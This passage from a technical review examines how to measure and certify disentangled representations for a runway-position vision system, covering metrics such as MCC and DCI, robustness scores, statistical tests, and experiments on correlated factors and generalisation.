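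Disentanglement metrics were judged against four requirements. A score should not change when the factors become correlated but the encoder stays the same. It should equal 1 if the code recovers every factor that can vary freely, and fall if any of these is missing. It should not change when the code has spare coordinates. And it should be close to 0 for a code unrelated to the factors. No metric met all four.

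| Metric | Ignores correlation | Detects real losses | Ignores spare coordinates | Near 0 for random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | No | No | No | No |
| Linear $R^2$ | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| MIG | No | No | No | Partly |

Correlation can make a mixed code look clean. Suppose the code is $(a+0.5b,\ 0.5a+b)$. If the two factors have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, Joshi and colleagues' formula gives

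$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1+0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25+\rho}}$$

MCC for an entangled code can rise with the correlation between factors, from 0.89 when they are independent to 0.99 at a correlation of 0.9, which a steady crosswind might produce. It can also fall, as it does for $(a+b,\ a-b)$, from 0.71 to 0.60 over the same range. In the experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for entangled codes. DCI distinguished entangled codes from clean ones better than MCC did, but it fell almost to 0 under moderate mixing, which made a repairable code look useless. MIG penalised even perfect codes, falling from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

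Joshi and colleagues tested how the metrics respond to missing factors by dropping some of ten independent factors. MCC stayed at 1 even with a single factor left, because it averages only the available pairs. $R^2$ fell to about the share of factors that remained. They also report perfect DCI disentanglement with nine of the ten factors lost, and prove that the score approaches 1 as the sample grows. In their proof, a lost factor has almost no importance for any coordinate, so it drops out of the weighted average. But if the importances for every factor must add up to 1, as in the definition above, the one surviving coordinate gets full importance for all ten factors and scores 0. Their results for 1,000 samples show DCI declining as factors are dropped, so the outcome probably depends on the implementation.

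A missing factor is harmless if the others determine it. For example, the aircraft's yaw and the sun's bearing relative to the runway determine the sun's bearing relative to the aircraft's nose. An assessor who listed all three as factors would penalise a code that stored only two, even though the code had lost no information. $R^2$ and DCI detected this redundancy when one factor determined another, but no metric detected it when two factors were needed to determine a third.

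Spare coordinates had opposite effects on different scores. When each factor was spread over several coordinates, as an angle is over its sine and cosine, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to 0.65 with ten. For linearly mixed codes, DCI rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to 0.80 with ten, even though the factors were still mixed. Because Valentin's style block has spare coordinates, its scores are hard to compare with those of a smaller block.

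Random codes score above 0 because MCC searches for the best match, and a longer code offers more chances of an accidental one. With $n$ test pictures, a chance correlation is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the best of $m$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

With 200 labelled pictures, the formula predicts that pure noise will have an MCC of 0.15 for a code of 10 numbers and 0.29 for one of 4,096, the size of some language models' internal representations. Its estimates can be far too low for small samples. In one case with half as many coordinates as samples, it predicted 0.48, but the observed MCC was about 0.83.

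They advise against trusting MCC when $m/n$ exceeds 0.1, but by their own formula that ratio does not determine the effect. The formula gives 0.21 for 10 coordinates and 100 pictures but 0.04 for 1,000 coordinates and 10,000 pictures, although the ratio is 0.1 in both cases. Scoring a random code of the same size on the same number of pictures, which they also advise, is safer.

Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ when factors are correlated, because it passes two of the four tests outright. But $R^2$ is robust to correlation partly because it does not test for mixing. It can show that the content block contains the offset, but not that the offset has its own coordinate or that the block is free of style.

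### Checks that change one factor at a time

A more direct test is to hold the offset fixed, change everything else and see whether the offset code moves. Shu and colleagues turned their definition of consistency into a score of this kind. In the version for encoders, let $x$ and $x'$ be two pictures that share the factors in $I$, let $y$ and $y'$ be two unrelated pictures, and let $e_I$ be the part of the encoder that outputs the code for $I$. The normalised consistency score is

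$$\tilde c(I) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|e_I(x) - e_I(x')\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|e_I(y) - e_I(y')\|^2}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are independent and have equal variance, a code equal to $a$ plus a constant scores 1, $a+0.3b$ scores 0.92 and $a+b$ scores 0.5. Computing the score requires pairs of pictures that share a factor value, but not measured positions, so a team can use real pictures taken at the same painted line on different days. Shu and colleagues point out that the metrics in use at the time all required the true factor values.

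A perfect code scores 1 whatever the correlation between the factors, but an imperfect code's score depends on that correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the score of $a+b$ rises from 0.5 to 0.95, because two pictures with the same offset now have nearly the same yaw. A code that records only whether the aircraft is left or right of centre also scores 1, so consistency has to be reported with a measure of accuracy.

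The consistency score is an average, which can hide a rare failure. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, proposed the interventional robustness score, which uses the worst case. For the offset code, the steps are:

1. Fix the offset at one value and average the code over all style conditions and yaws.
2. Set the style factors and the yaw to each combination of their values, average the code again, and record the largest distance from the first average.
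3. Repeat this for every offset and average the largest distances.
4. Divide by the largest distance between any code and the overall average, and subtract the result from 1.

Suppose the offset code is exactly right except in the 1% of pictures with low sun, where it shifts by the equivalent of 5 metres. The consistency score is then 0.99, but the interventional robustness score is 0.67.

Suter and colleagues found a similar coordinate in a trained model. It tracked the size of a shape and ranked in the top 18% of 50 coordinates on a DCI-style score and in the top third on a score that used mutual information. But it also changed when the shape's position or orientation changed, and its robustness score was in the bottom 4%. The scores also ranked whole models differently. Of five methods, the one that ranked first for robustness ranked last on the DCI-style score.

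The calculation can use recorded data instead of interventions if every picture has labels for all the factors and the recordings cover the relevant combinations. It reweights the pictures to remove correlations that come from a common cause, such as a crosswind that affects both offset and yaw, but it assumes that no factor causes another. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) omits the score for its physics simulations, where some factors cause others, because changing a cause must also change the code for its effect. If a runway team listed both the time of day and the length of the shadows as factors, the score would penalise a correct code because the time of day affects shadow length.

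### Valentin's two tests for certification

Valentin proposes two statistical tests as evidence for a certifier. The first fits a linear model that predicts each content factor from the content coordinates. For each coefficient $\hat\beta_j$ it computes

$$T_j = \frac{\hat\beta_j}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2\,(X^\top X)^{-1}_{jj}}}$$

where $X$ holds the codes of the test pictures and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's errors. A large $T_j$ means the coefficient is probably not zero. The encoder passes if exactly one coordinate is significant for each factor, at a level of 5% for example, and no coordinate serves two factors.

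The second test checks for leakage by predicting each labelled style factor, such as the time of day, from the content coordinates. By Valentin's criterion, the encoder passes if no coefficient differs significantly from zero.

The tests are simple and they catch some real faults. The first rejects $(a+0.3b,\ b)$, given enough pictures, because both coordinates help to predict the offset. The second, however, can miss a large leak. Suppose $s$ is the sun's bearing from the runway's direction, scaled to run evenly from −1 on the left to 1 on the right and independent of the offset. Glare depends on how far the sun is to the side, but not on which side, and the encoder stores

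$$z = a + 0.5\,s^2$$

The covariance between $z$ and $s$ is $0.5\,\mathbb{E}[s^3]$, which is 0 because the values on the left cancel those on the right. The true coefficient is therefore 0, and this encoder passes the test about 95% of the time, however many pictures the team collects. Yet a linear head fitted to $z$ places the aircraft 4.7 metres further to the right when the sun is fully to one side than when it is straight ahead.

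A more powerful probe does not help if it also predicts the style factor $s$ from the code $z$. For any value of $z$, the sun is equally likely to be on the left or the right, so the best prediction is always 0. The probe has to predict $z$ from $s$ instead. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) fits a small network to each matched pair of variables before computing the correlation, and a network like this would detect the leak if it predicted $z$ from $s$. Sharing pairs would also reveal it, giving the encoder a consistency score of 0.94.

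Even when a leak is linear, failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true, because the test may have too little data. If a content coordinate and a style factor have a true correlation of 0.1, a test on 100 pictures detects it only about 17% of the time. A developer could therefore make the encoder more likely to pass by collecting fewer pictures. Running many tests, on the other hand, makes a good encoder more likely to fail. With two content coordinates and ten style factors there are 20 coefficients to test, and if the tests were independent, a perfect encoder would fail at least one of them 64% of the time.

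Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test presumes that the encoder leaks too much until the data show otherwise. The assessor first sets the largest acceptable leak, and the encoder passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. For a correlation near 0, the 95% interval extends about 0.20 either way with 100 pictures and 0.06 with 1,000, so more data helps a good encoder pass.

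A perfect encoder also fails Valentin's second test if content and style are correlated in the test pictures. For example, if most pictures from the left come from the morning, the offset itself predicts the time of day. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) proposes a score, T-MEX, that avoids this by testing whether a coordinate depends on a factor once all the other factors are known. T-MEX counts how often the results differ from the expected pattern. Its errors depend on the significance level and power of the tests, and Joshi and colleagues found that it did not fully meet any of their four requirements.

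### A protocol for an assessor

The test data should break any correlations in the training data. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) trains on correlated data and scores disentanglement on uncorrelated test sets. For the runway, the assessor can use a simulator to combine every offset and yaw with every kind of light, and a smaller set of real pictures to check whether the results carry over. The assessor could then combine the following measurements.

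| Question | Measurement | Data | Ground truth required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the content block contain offset and yaw? | Held-out $R^2$ for each factor, and the head's largest errors in metres and degrees | Real and simulated | Measured offset and yaw |
| Does each factor have its own coordinate? | Pearson and Spearman MCC, with DCI | Independent factors | Measured offset and yaw |
| Does style usually affect the content code? | Normalised consistency | Real sharing pairs across days and runways | Knowledge that two positions match |
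| Can rare conditions affect it? | Interventional robustness | Simulated, all combinations | Values of every factor |
| Could chance explain the scores? | The same scores for a random code | The same pictures | The same labels |

If Spearman MCC is near 1 and Pearson MCC is lower, the coordinates are probably separate but distorted, and the code fails Valentin's condition on distance. If $R^2$ is near 1 and both versions of MCC are low, the factors are probably mixed linearly.

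Scores differ in how much ground truth they need. The standard DCI procedure in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* fits its probes to 10,000 labelled points and tests them on another 5,000. A team that chose weak labels to avoid measuring positions would probably have to run this procedure in the simulator. Sharing pairs are easier to obtain, but their positions have to match closely because a half-metre mismatch looks the same as a half-metre leak.

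Before testing, the assessor should set a separate limit for each measurement, in metres and degrees where possible. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) orders models by their average rank on four scores from different families. Averaging is reasonable for comparing methods, but in certification a good average could hide a dangerous leak.

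All these measurements concern the encoder. If the team also wants to use the decoder in a proof, the assessor has to change one code coordinate at a time and measure the offset and yaw in the generated pictures by an independent method, such as the geometry of the sidelines.

Another advantage of real sharing pairs over the simulator is that pictures from different days also differ in style factors nobody thought to list, such as worn paint or dirt on the lens. The interventional robustness score covers only labelled factors.

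## When factors are correlated, labels are wrong or assumptions fail

The guarantees for weak labels depend on assumptions about the factors, the labels and the camera, some of which will not hold for a real runway. Some failures produce a code that mixes the factors, which a hundred labels can largely correct, but with others the method recovers almost nothing.

### Correlated factors share coordinates

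Suppose a team collects all its pictures at an airport with a crosswind that pushes aircraft to the right and turns their noses the same way. Let $a$ and $b$ now be the offset and yaw in standard deviations from their averages, jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. A VAE's prior treats the coordinates of the code as independent. A code with one coordinate for $a$ and another for $b$ cannot match this prior, because rescaling two dependent variables separately never makes them independent. But this code can:

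$$z_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{3.8}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{0.2}}$$

The two coordinates are independent and standard normal. The first measures how far the aircraft has moved along the usual crosswind pattern, and the second measures how far it departs from that pattern, so neither is the offset or the yaw.

The training objective therefore favours the wrong code, the one that mixes the factors. If the factors were independent, unlabelled pictures could not distinguish a mixed code from a separated one. When the factors are correlated, keeping them separate lowers the best achievable average log-likelihood by $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This reduction is 0.83 at a correlation of 0.9 but only 0.05 at 0.3. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proved more generally that if the prior is independent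 and the true factors are not, only an entangled model can reach the optimal likelihood.

The researchers then trained 4,260 models to see how much this matters in practice. They trained 2,880 of them with six unsupervised VAE methods on three sets of images, making one pair of factors correlated in each training set. The pair's values lay near a straight line from the lowest values of both factors to the highest, with Gaussian scatter $\sigma$ around it, measured relative to the factors' ranges. A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. The table shows how hard it was to separate the two factors in the learned codes, with higher scores meaning more entanglement.

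| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical score for other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites (flat shapes): orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D (robot arm): two directions of movement | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two, where the models separated even uncorrelated factors less well.

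In models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D images, two coordinates typically followed the long and short axes of the correlation, like $z_1$ and $z_2$ above. An engineer can detect this by changing one coordinate at a time and checking whether both factors change. An overall score may not reveal this mixing. Of the 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated images, the one with the best DCI score still mixed object size with viewing angle.

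*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) points out that when factors are dependent, each part of even a perfectly disentangled code contains information about other factors. If offset and yaw have a correlation of 0.9, a perfect offset coordinate explains 81% of the variance in yaw, so its ability to predict yaw is not a sign of failure.

### Repairing a correlated code

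The mixed codes still encoded the factors. The same Shapes3D model could reconstruct images of large objects at small viewing angles, a combination absent from its training data. The codes for these images were also where one would expect from extrapolating the pattern of the training codes.

This suggests that a simple correction might be enough. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two mixed coordinates to the two true factors and replaced the coordinates with its predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at $\sigma = 0.2$, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at $\sigma = 0.4$. With 10,000 labels, the scores were 0.15 and 0.10. The linear correction failed in some cases where the two factors were spread over more than two coordinates, or where a factor, such as colour, had no natural order. A nonlinear correction helped in those cases.

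In Valentin's design, the head can make the same correction when the content block mixes offset with yaw. A correlation between content and style is more serious. If the crosswind also brings rain, a content coordinate may blend offset with rain in a way the head cannot undo.

Weak supervision can prevent the mixing during training. The researchers trained Ada-GVAE on pairs that differed in exactly one factor. When that factor was one of the correlated two, they drew its new value from those plausible given the other, so the pairs preserved the correlation. The models often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation was. Locatello and colleagues' proof assumes independent factors, but pairs still contain the necessary information as long as one factor can change while the other stays fixed. In the crosswind example, the yaw at any given offset still has 44% of its usual spread.

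Another remedy is to stop rewarding independence. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) recombines parts of the codes of different images and trains the model so that the results are valid images. With one to three correlated pairs of factors in Shapes3D, the method's DCI score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, a difference smaller than the variation between its three training runs. The paper gives the strength of the correlation both as a correlation of 0.1 and as $\sigma = 0.1$, so it is unclear how hard this test was. The second would be a stronger correlation than any Träuble and colleagues tried.

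The cause of the correlation also matters. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* strictly requires that no factor affects another. A correlation meets this condition if it arises because a crosswind changes both offset and yaw. However, an aircraft that rolls forward with its nose to the right also drifts right, so yaw affects offset and the condition fails.

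### Labels that omit a change

Pair labels can introduce mixing even when the factors are independent. Locatello and colleagues found that the older, non-adaptive methods perform worse when a label identifies only one of several changes, because they average out the others.

Suppose a label records only that the yaw changed between two pictures, but a cloud also covered the sun. The decoder then receives the same lighting code for a bright picture and a dull one. Only the yaw coordinate can differ, so training can reduce the error by storing brightness there. The incomplete label therefore encourages the leak of style into content that Valentin's argument rules out.

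Two signs of this fault are a high reconstruction error on the labelled pairs and a yaw code that changes with the lighting when the yaw stays the same. Ada-GVAE avoids the problem by ignoring the labels. Locatello and colleagues suggest that combining the two approaches might work even better when the labels are incomplete. For example, a method could always leave the yaw coordinate free and use Ada-GVAE's threshold for the rest.

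Valentin's version is safer in this respect because its labels list the factors that stayed the same. If a label omits a shared factor, the method averages one fewer coordinate and loses some information, but it does not erase a real change.

Wrongly labelling two pictures as sharing a factor does cause harm. If two pictures labelled as taken from the same painted line were really taken half a metre apart, averaging removes that difference from the offset coordinate, and training then tends to push it into the style block. The head might hardly be affected, but changing a style code would now move the runway in the generated picture. A proof over all styles depends on the runway staying in place when the style code changes.

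### Small departures from the theory

No real camera satisfies an identifiability theorem exactly. Some guarantees weaken gradually as the assumptions become less accurate, and others collapse at once.

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, prove a gradual result for decoders that are close to a local isometry. In a local isometry, a small step in the factors always changes the picture by the same distance, whatever the starting point and direction. If this holds exactly and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, an earlier theorem recovers them up to order and sign. Let $\Theta$ measure how far the decoder departs from a local isometry, taken over the whole range of the factors. When $\Theta$ is small enough,

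$$\text{MCC} \geq 1 - C\,\Theta^2$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on the decoder. Halving $\Theta$ cuts the largest possible shortfall from a perfect score to a quarter of its size. If $\Theta$ is large, the right-hand side is negative and the bound is uninformative.

The bound applies only if the team chooses the model closest to a local isometry among all those that fit the data, then applies linear ICA to its code. Other models that fit equally well can be completely wrong, and finding the right one is a hard optimisation problem. The result also assumes independent factors and unlimited data. The runway fits the local isometry condition as poorly as it fits the related conditions on orthogonality and distance, so $\Theta$ is probably not small.

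If the factors are Gaussian and the decoder is piecewise linear, the factors can in theory be recovered up to an affine transformation. But with enough pieces, such a decoder can approximate any continuous function, including those for which recovery is impossible. Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrate this with two Gaussian factors and a twist that rotates each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The twist moves individual points but leaves their overall distribution unchanged. A piecewise linear approximation of the twist is identifiable in theory, but its data look almost exactly like data with no twist.

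A VAE trained on such data, starting at the correct solution, moved away from it to a simple rotation of the data. The assumption was true, but the evidence for it in the data was too weak to outweigh the network's bias toward simple functions. A guarantee of this kind has little practical value, because a tiny error in the assumption voids the guarantee while barely changing the fit to the data. Polynomial decoders have the same weakness.

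*Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies noise that depends on the factors. Suppose rough ground near the edge of the runway shakes the camera, so the picture blurs more as the offset grows. Earlier theorems assume that the picture has three parts that are independent given the factors. Camera shake blurs all three together, so the assumption fails.

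In their analysis, each state of the factors has a numerical signature, and the violation can shift a signature by at most $\kappa P$. Here $P$ bounds the size of the violation and $\kappa$ is a constant of at least 1. If the shifts are too small for neighbouring signatures to be confused, the factors remain exactly recoverable up to an invertible function. Beyond that threshold, the recovery error $\varepsilon$ satisfies

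$$\varepsilon \leq \frac{\kappa P + \hat\kappa \hat P}{c}$$

where $\hat\kappa$ and $\hat P$ are the same quantities for the learned model, and $c$ reflects how strongly a change in the factors changes the distribution of the picture. The bound on the error grows in proportion to the violation, so this guarantee also weakens gradually.

However, both results recover the factors only as a group, separating offset and yaw from the blur but not from each other. Separating offset from yaw requires further conditions, such as independent factors that each affect a distinctive set of pixels, and even then Li and colleagues prove this only below the threshold. The exact result also requires gaps between signatures. A continuous factor such as offset would seem to have no gaps between the signatures of neighbouring values, so only the approximate bound would apply.

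To address this, the researchers give the noise its own encoder and let its distribution depend on the factors. On synthetic data, this method recovered the factors better than five alternatives, both below and above the threshold. Its scores fell when the researchers removed the link between the noise and the factors.

### A test with real light

Causal representation learning seeks to recover factors that may influence one another, and often how they do so. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three such methods on a physical system, a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. They controlled five factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters.

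The filters dim the light by a factor that depends on $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their angles. Reflections from their frames also show each angle separately. An ordinary supervised network could read all five factors from the images. The researchers also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to test each method with and without the imperfections of real measurements.

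| Method | Information given in training | Result on real data | Result on simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Six sets of 10,000 images, with shifts in individual factors | MCC of 0.29 | MCC of 0.89 |
| Multiview | Images and sensor readings that share some factors | Recovered the colours but not the filter angles | About the same |
| CITRIS (for sequences) | Which factor the researchers altered at each step | Average $R^2$ of 0.09 between matched codes and factors | Average $R^2$ of 0.12 |

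The contrastive method assumes that the factors determine the image exactly. It worked fairly well in the simulator, where this was true, but failed on real images, so the researchers attribute the failure to noise. The noise came from lamp flicker and the sensors, and its strength depended partly on the filter angles, which makes it the kind of noise that Li and colleagues study.

The other two methods failed even without noise, so real-world imperfections cannot be the whole explanation. The multiview result is especially puzzling because one of the inputs was a sensor that measured a filter's angle almost perfectly, and the method only had to find the same quantity in the image. The sensor's encoder learned the angle but the image encoder did not, although a supervised network with the same architecture could learn it from the image. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the angle is hard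 to find in the image without labels. They could not establish why CITRIS failed.

To rule out simple mistakes, they reproduced the methods' original synthetic experiments, searched over many training settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods. They did not test Ada-GVAE or Valentin's design. The most similar method they tested was the multiview one, which also learns from what two observations share. Yaw is much easier to see in a runway picture than a filter's angle is in the tunnel, so the same failure might not occur with runway pictures. Even if the methods had succeeded in the tunnel, they could still have failed elsewhere.

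A runway team could use the same comparisons to locate a fault:

1. Train a supervised network on a small set of real pictures with measured positions. If it fails, the pictures may not show the factors clearly enough, or the network may be unsuitable.
2. Train the weakly supervised method on simulated pictures that meet its assumptions. If it fails here, the problem lies in the training procedure, the network or the amount of data.
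3. Train the same method on real pictures. If only this step fails, the real pictures probably violate one of the assumptions.

### Factors linked by a physical law

In all these cases there was a correct set of factors to recover. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit in which there is no single correct set. Someone measures the temperature $T$, the resistance $R$, the current $I$ and the voltage $V$, and two laws connect them:

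$$R = R_0\,(1 + \alpha(T - T_0)), \qquad V = IR$$

Here $R_0$ is the resistance at the reference temperature $T_0$, and $\alpha$ is a property of the material. Only two of the four factors can vary freely. As long as current flows, any two determine the others, except for temperature and resistance, which determine each other but not the current. So five different pairs of factors each give a complete description.

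Whether a code is disentangled depends on which factors are listed. Taking logarithms turns the second law into $\log V = \log I + \log R$. A code that stores $\log I$ and $\log V$ in separate coordinates separates current from voltage, but if the chosen factors are current and resistance, its second coordinate mixes the two.

No experiment can change the voltage while holding both current and resistance fixed. A change pair for voltage alone therefore cannot exist, and it is meaningless to ask whether a voltage coordinate leaves the other two unchanged. This differs from correlation, where the factors can still be separated. A thermostat might make temperature and current rise together, but an experimenter could disconnect it and vary them separately, just as a runway team can wait for a calm day.

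A similar law applies to video of a landing. If the tyres do not skid, the aircraft's sideways speed equals its ground speed multiplied by the sine of its yaw, so at 30 metres per second and a yaw of 5 degrees it drifts 2.6 metres every second. A network could store either ground speed and yaw or sideways speed and yaw, and both codes would fully describe the motion as long as the yaw is not zero. Joshi and colleagues argue that the appropriate choice depends on the task and that nobody can determine it from the representation. The landing task requires offset and yaw as content factors, but the team must still choose which remaining quantities to treat as separate factors before it can judge whether a code has separated them.

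## Testing whether disentangled models fail less often

A team that has recovered the offset and the yaw must still show that a predictor built on them makes fewer or smaller errors than an ordinary network when conditions change. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and their results seem to conflict. Differences in what changed between training and testing, and in whether the encoder had already trained on that change, explain much of the conflict.

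### Four kinds of test

| Test | Training pictures | Pictures in use |
|---|---|---|
| One factor fixed, then varied | Mornings only | Any time of day |
| New combinations of familiar values | Fog near the centreline, clear air everywhere else | Fog, five metres left of centre |
| Values outside the training range | No snow | Snow |
| Adversarial inputs | Ordinary pictures | A picture that someone has altered to cause an error |

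A picture can be new to one part of a model but not to another. Suppose a team trains its encoder on unlabelled pictures from the whole day but measures positions only in the morning. Afternoon pictures are then new to the head, which was trained on the measured positions, but not to the encoder. This is likely because unlabelled pictures cost less to collect than measured positions. If the team had only morning pictures, afternoon pictures would be new to both parts.

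Suter and colleagues give a reason to expect some benefit from recovering the factors. If no factor causes another, the process that turns factors into pictures stays the same when some values become more or less common. An encoder that correctly reverses this process therefore stays correct. Like the guarantees for weak labels, however, this argument covers only combinations of factors that appear in the training pictures.

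### When the encoder has already seen the change

Locatello and colleagues tested encoders they had trained with Ada-GVAE on unlabelled pairs. They took 10,000 labelled images in which one factor always had the same value, and trained boosted decision trees to predict another factor from the code. In the test images, the fixed factor took every value except that one. For instance, the trees might learn to recognise shapes from red objects alone and then have to recognise them in every other colour.

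On three of their five data sets, they repeated this ten times for each predicted factor, fixing a randomly chosen factor each time. The other two data sets were too small, since fixing a factor could leave as few as 96 images. The trees were less accurate than on an ordinary test, but the two ranges of accuracy overlapped a lot, and the trees did much better than guessing based on how common each value was. Codes with higher disentanglement scores gave more accurate predictions under the shift, as did codes with lower reconstruction loss.

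A small calculation shows how this benefit can arise. Let $a$ be offset/10 and let $s$ be the time of day, from −1 at dawn to 1 at dusk. All the measured positions come from pictures at $s=-0.5$, and the system later runs at $s=0.5$. The two predictors are a linear head with a slight penalty on large weights and a decision tree, which splits the data on one coordinate at a time and here uses only the first. The DCI scores are calculated with $a$ and $s$ varying freely.

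| Code | DCI disentanglement | Error of the linear head | Error of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,\ s)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(a+0.3s,\ s)$ | 0.58 | 3 metres | up to 3 metres |
| $(a+s,\ a-s)$ | 0 | 0 | up to 10 metres |

In the second code, the first coordinate also varies with the time of day. The head could correct for this by subtracting 0.3 times the second coordinate, but that coordinate never varied in the labelled pictures, so the head gives it no weight. In the third code, both coordinates vary equally with the offset. The head averages them, which cancels out the time of day. The tree uses only one coordinate, so the time of day still affects its output.

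The linear head therefore does better with the code that scores 0 than with the one that scores 0.58. A disentanglement score can predict robustness well for one kind of predictor and badly for another.

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, found such a difference in a larger experiment. They rendered a million images of a three-jointed robot finger pushing a cube around a bowl-shaped stage. The images varied in seven factors: the three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. Some factors were correlated because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. The finger also sometimes hid part of the cube. These images covered about 0.065% of the possible combinations of factor values. The researchers also took 1,809 photographs of the real robot and recorded all seven factors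 for each.

The researchers trained 1,080 β-VAEs, some on single images and others with Ada-GVAE on pairs that differed in one factor. The network from earlier studies could not capture all the factors, so they built a much deeper one. Only the models trained on pairs became highly disentangled, and 29% of those had a DCI score above 0.99.

In one set of tests, the encoder had trained on eight cube colours. The predictors learned from images with one or four of these colours, then predicted the other factors from images with the remaining colours. More disentangled codes gave smaller errors in every version of the test, and the most disentangled codes generally gave very low errors. The correlation was strong for boosted trees and mild for small neural networks. Dittadi and colleagues explain that trees work better with codes whose axes line up with the factors, whereas a neural network can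 learn to unmix a code if it has enough data and capacity.

### When the encoder has not seen the change

Dittadi and colleagues point out that the encoders in Locatello and colleagues' earlier experiment had trained on the entire data set. They therefore added two tests with images unlike any the encoder had trained on. One used four new cube colours in the same simulator, and the other used the photographs of the real robot. The predictors had trained on simulated images with all eight original colours.

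Disentanglement mattered much less here. With new colours, more disentangled codes still gave somewhat smaller errors when the predictor was a boosted tree. On real photographs, the relationship was minor at best.

Noise in the training images made a larger difference. Half the models trained on images with two kinds of random noise, fine speckle and broad patches of light and dark, designed to resemble the effects of real lighting. These models were significantly more accurate on the new colours and the real photographs. Noise had no effect when the encoder's training images already included the colours. Models trained with noise but without any photographs located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of its range on each axis, or about a centimetre.

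This suggests that a runway team would benefit from collecting unlabelled pictures in as many conditions as possible, even if it can measure positions in only a few of them. Disentanglement can then help the head work in the other conditions.

### New combinations of familiar values

An encoder may have been trained on images with fog and images with an aircraft well left of centre, but none with both. A disentangled code stores the two factors separately, which might help the encoder handle the combination, but researchers have reached different conclusions. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites some studies in which disentanglement and generalisation did not go together, and others in which disentanglement helped in specific settings.

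Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, removed selected images from two data sets of simple shapes and asked whether VAEs could redraw them. They compared three amounts of missing data:

- In the easiest condition, one small group of similar images was missing, such as ellipses of certain sizes and rotations in one corner. On the simpler data set this was one of 243 groups.
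- In the middle condition, a whole range was missing. For example, the training images included squares on the left and other shapes on both sides, but never a square on the right.
- In the hardest condition, the training images had no shape of any kind on the right.

The researchers tested six VAEs trained with different amounts of pressure towards disentanglement. All six redrew the missing images in the easiest condition, and none did in the other two, however disentangled they were. When a square appeared on the right, the more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. An engineer could easily mistake that clean but wrong shape for a correct one.

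None of these VAEs was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder that received the true factor values. It fitted the missing images somewhat better overall but still drew the wrong shape. They then trained a model to give one image a single property of another, a task that requires recombining factors. This produced highly disentangled codes. When a whole range of combinations was missing from training, however, the model's loss was 346 on the missing images and 50 on the training images. When the right half of the image was always empty in training, the losses were over 19,000 and 32, respectively. The researchers conclude that the models succeed in the easiest condition by interpolating between similar images, which doesn't require separate factors.

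Schott and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2021 after testing 17 learning approaches, including methods other than VAEs. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) reports that the models had moderate success on some artificial data sets but did much worse on more realistic images and in harder conditions.

### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

The aircraft's position estimate uses the encoder and the head, so a fault confined to the decoder would not affect it. *Lost in Latent Space* examined whether the fault is confined to the decoder. The researchers trained models with alignment scores typically above 0.95, again left out whole ranges of combinations, and looked at where the encoder placed the missing images in the code.

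The encoder also misplaced unseen combinations. On the two simplest data sets, their codes moved towards those of familiar combinations. On images of a robot arm, the shift was smaller but the codes became more variable. Models made larger errors in an object's shape than in its position, size or colour. For example, a square on the right typically became an ellipse in the correct place. This is mildly encouraging for the runway, where the model predicts position, but it is far from showing that the errors would stay within half a metre.

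Montero and colleagues also trained encoders without a decoder, giving them the true value of every factor as a label. These encoders failed in the same way, so the failure is not limited to weak supervision or VAEs. A runway team therefore could not expect to avoid it by measuring every position in its training set.

The models did succeed with some missing combinations. They could redraw a floor colour with a wall colour, or an object with a background colour, when the two had never appeared together. The researchers attribute this to the two factors affecting different pixels. A model can read floor and wall colours from separate parts of the image, but shape and position affect the same pixels, so the model has to learn how they combine.

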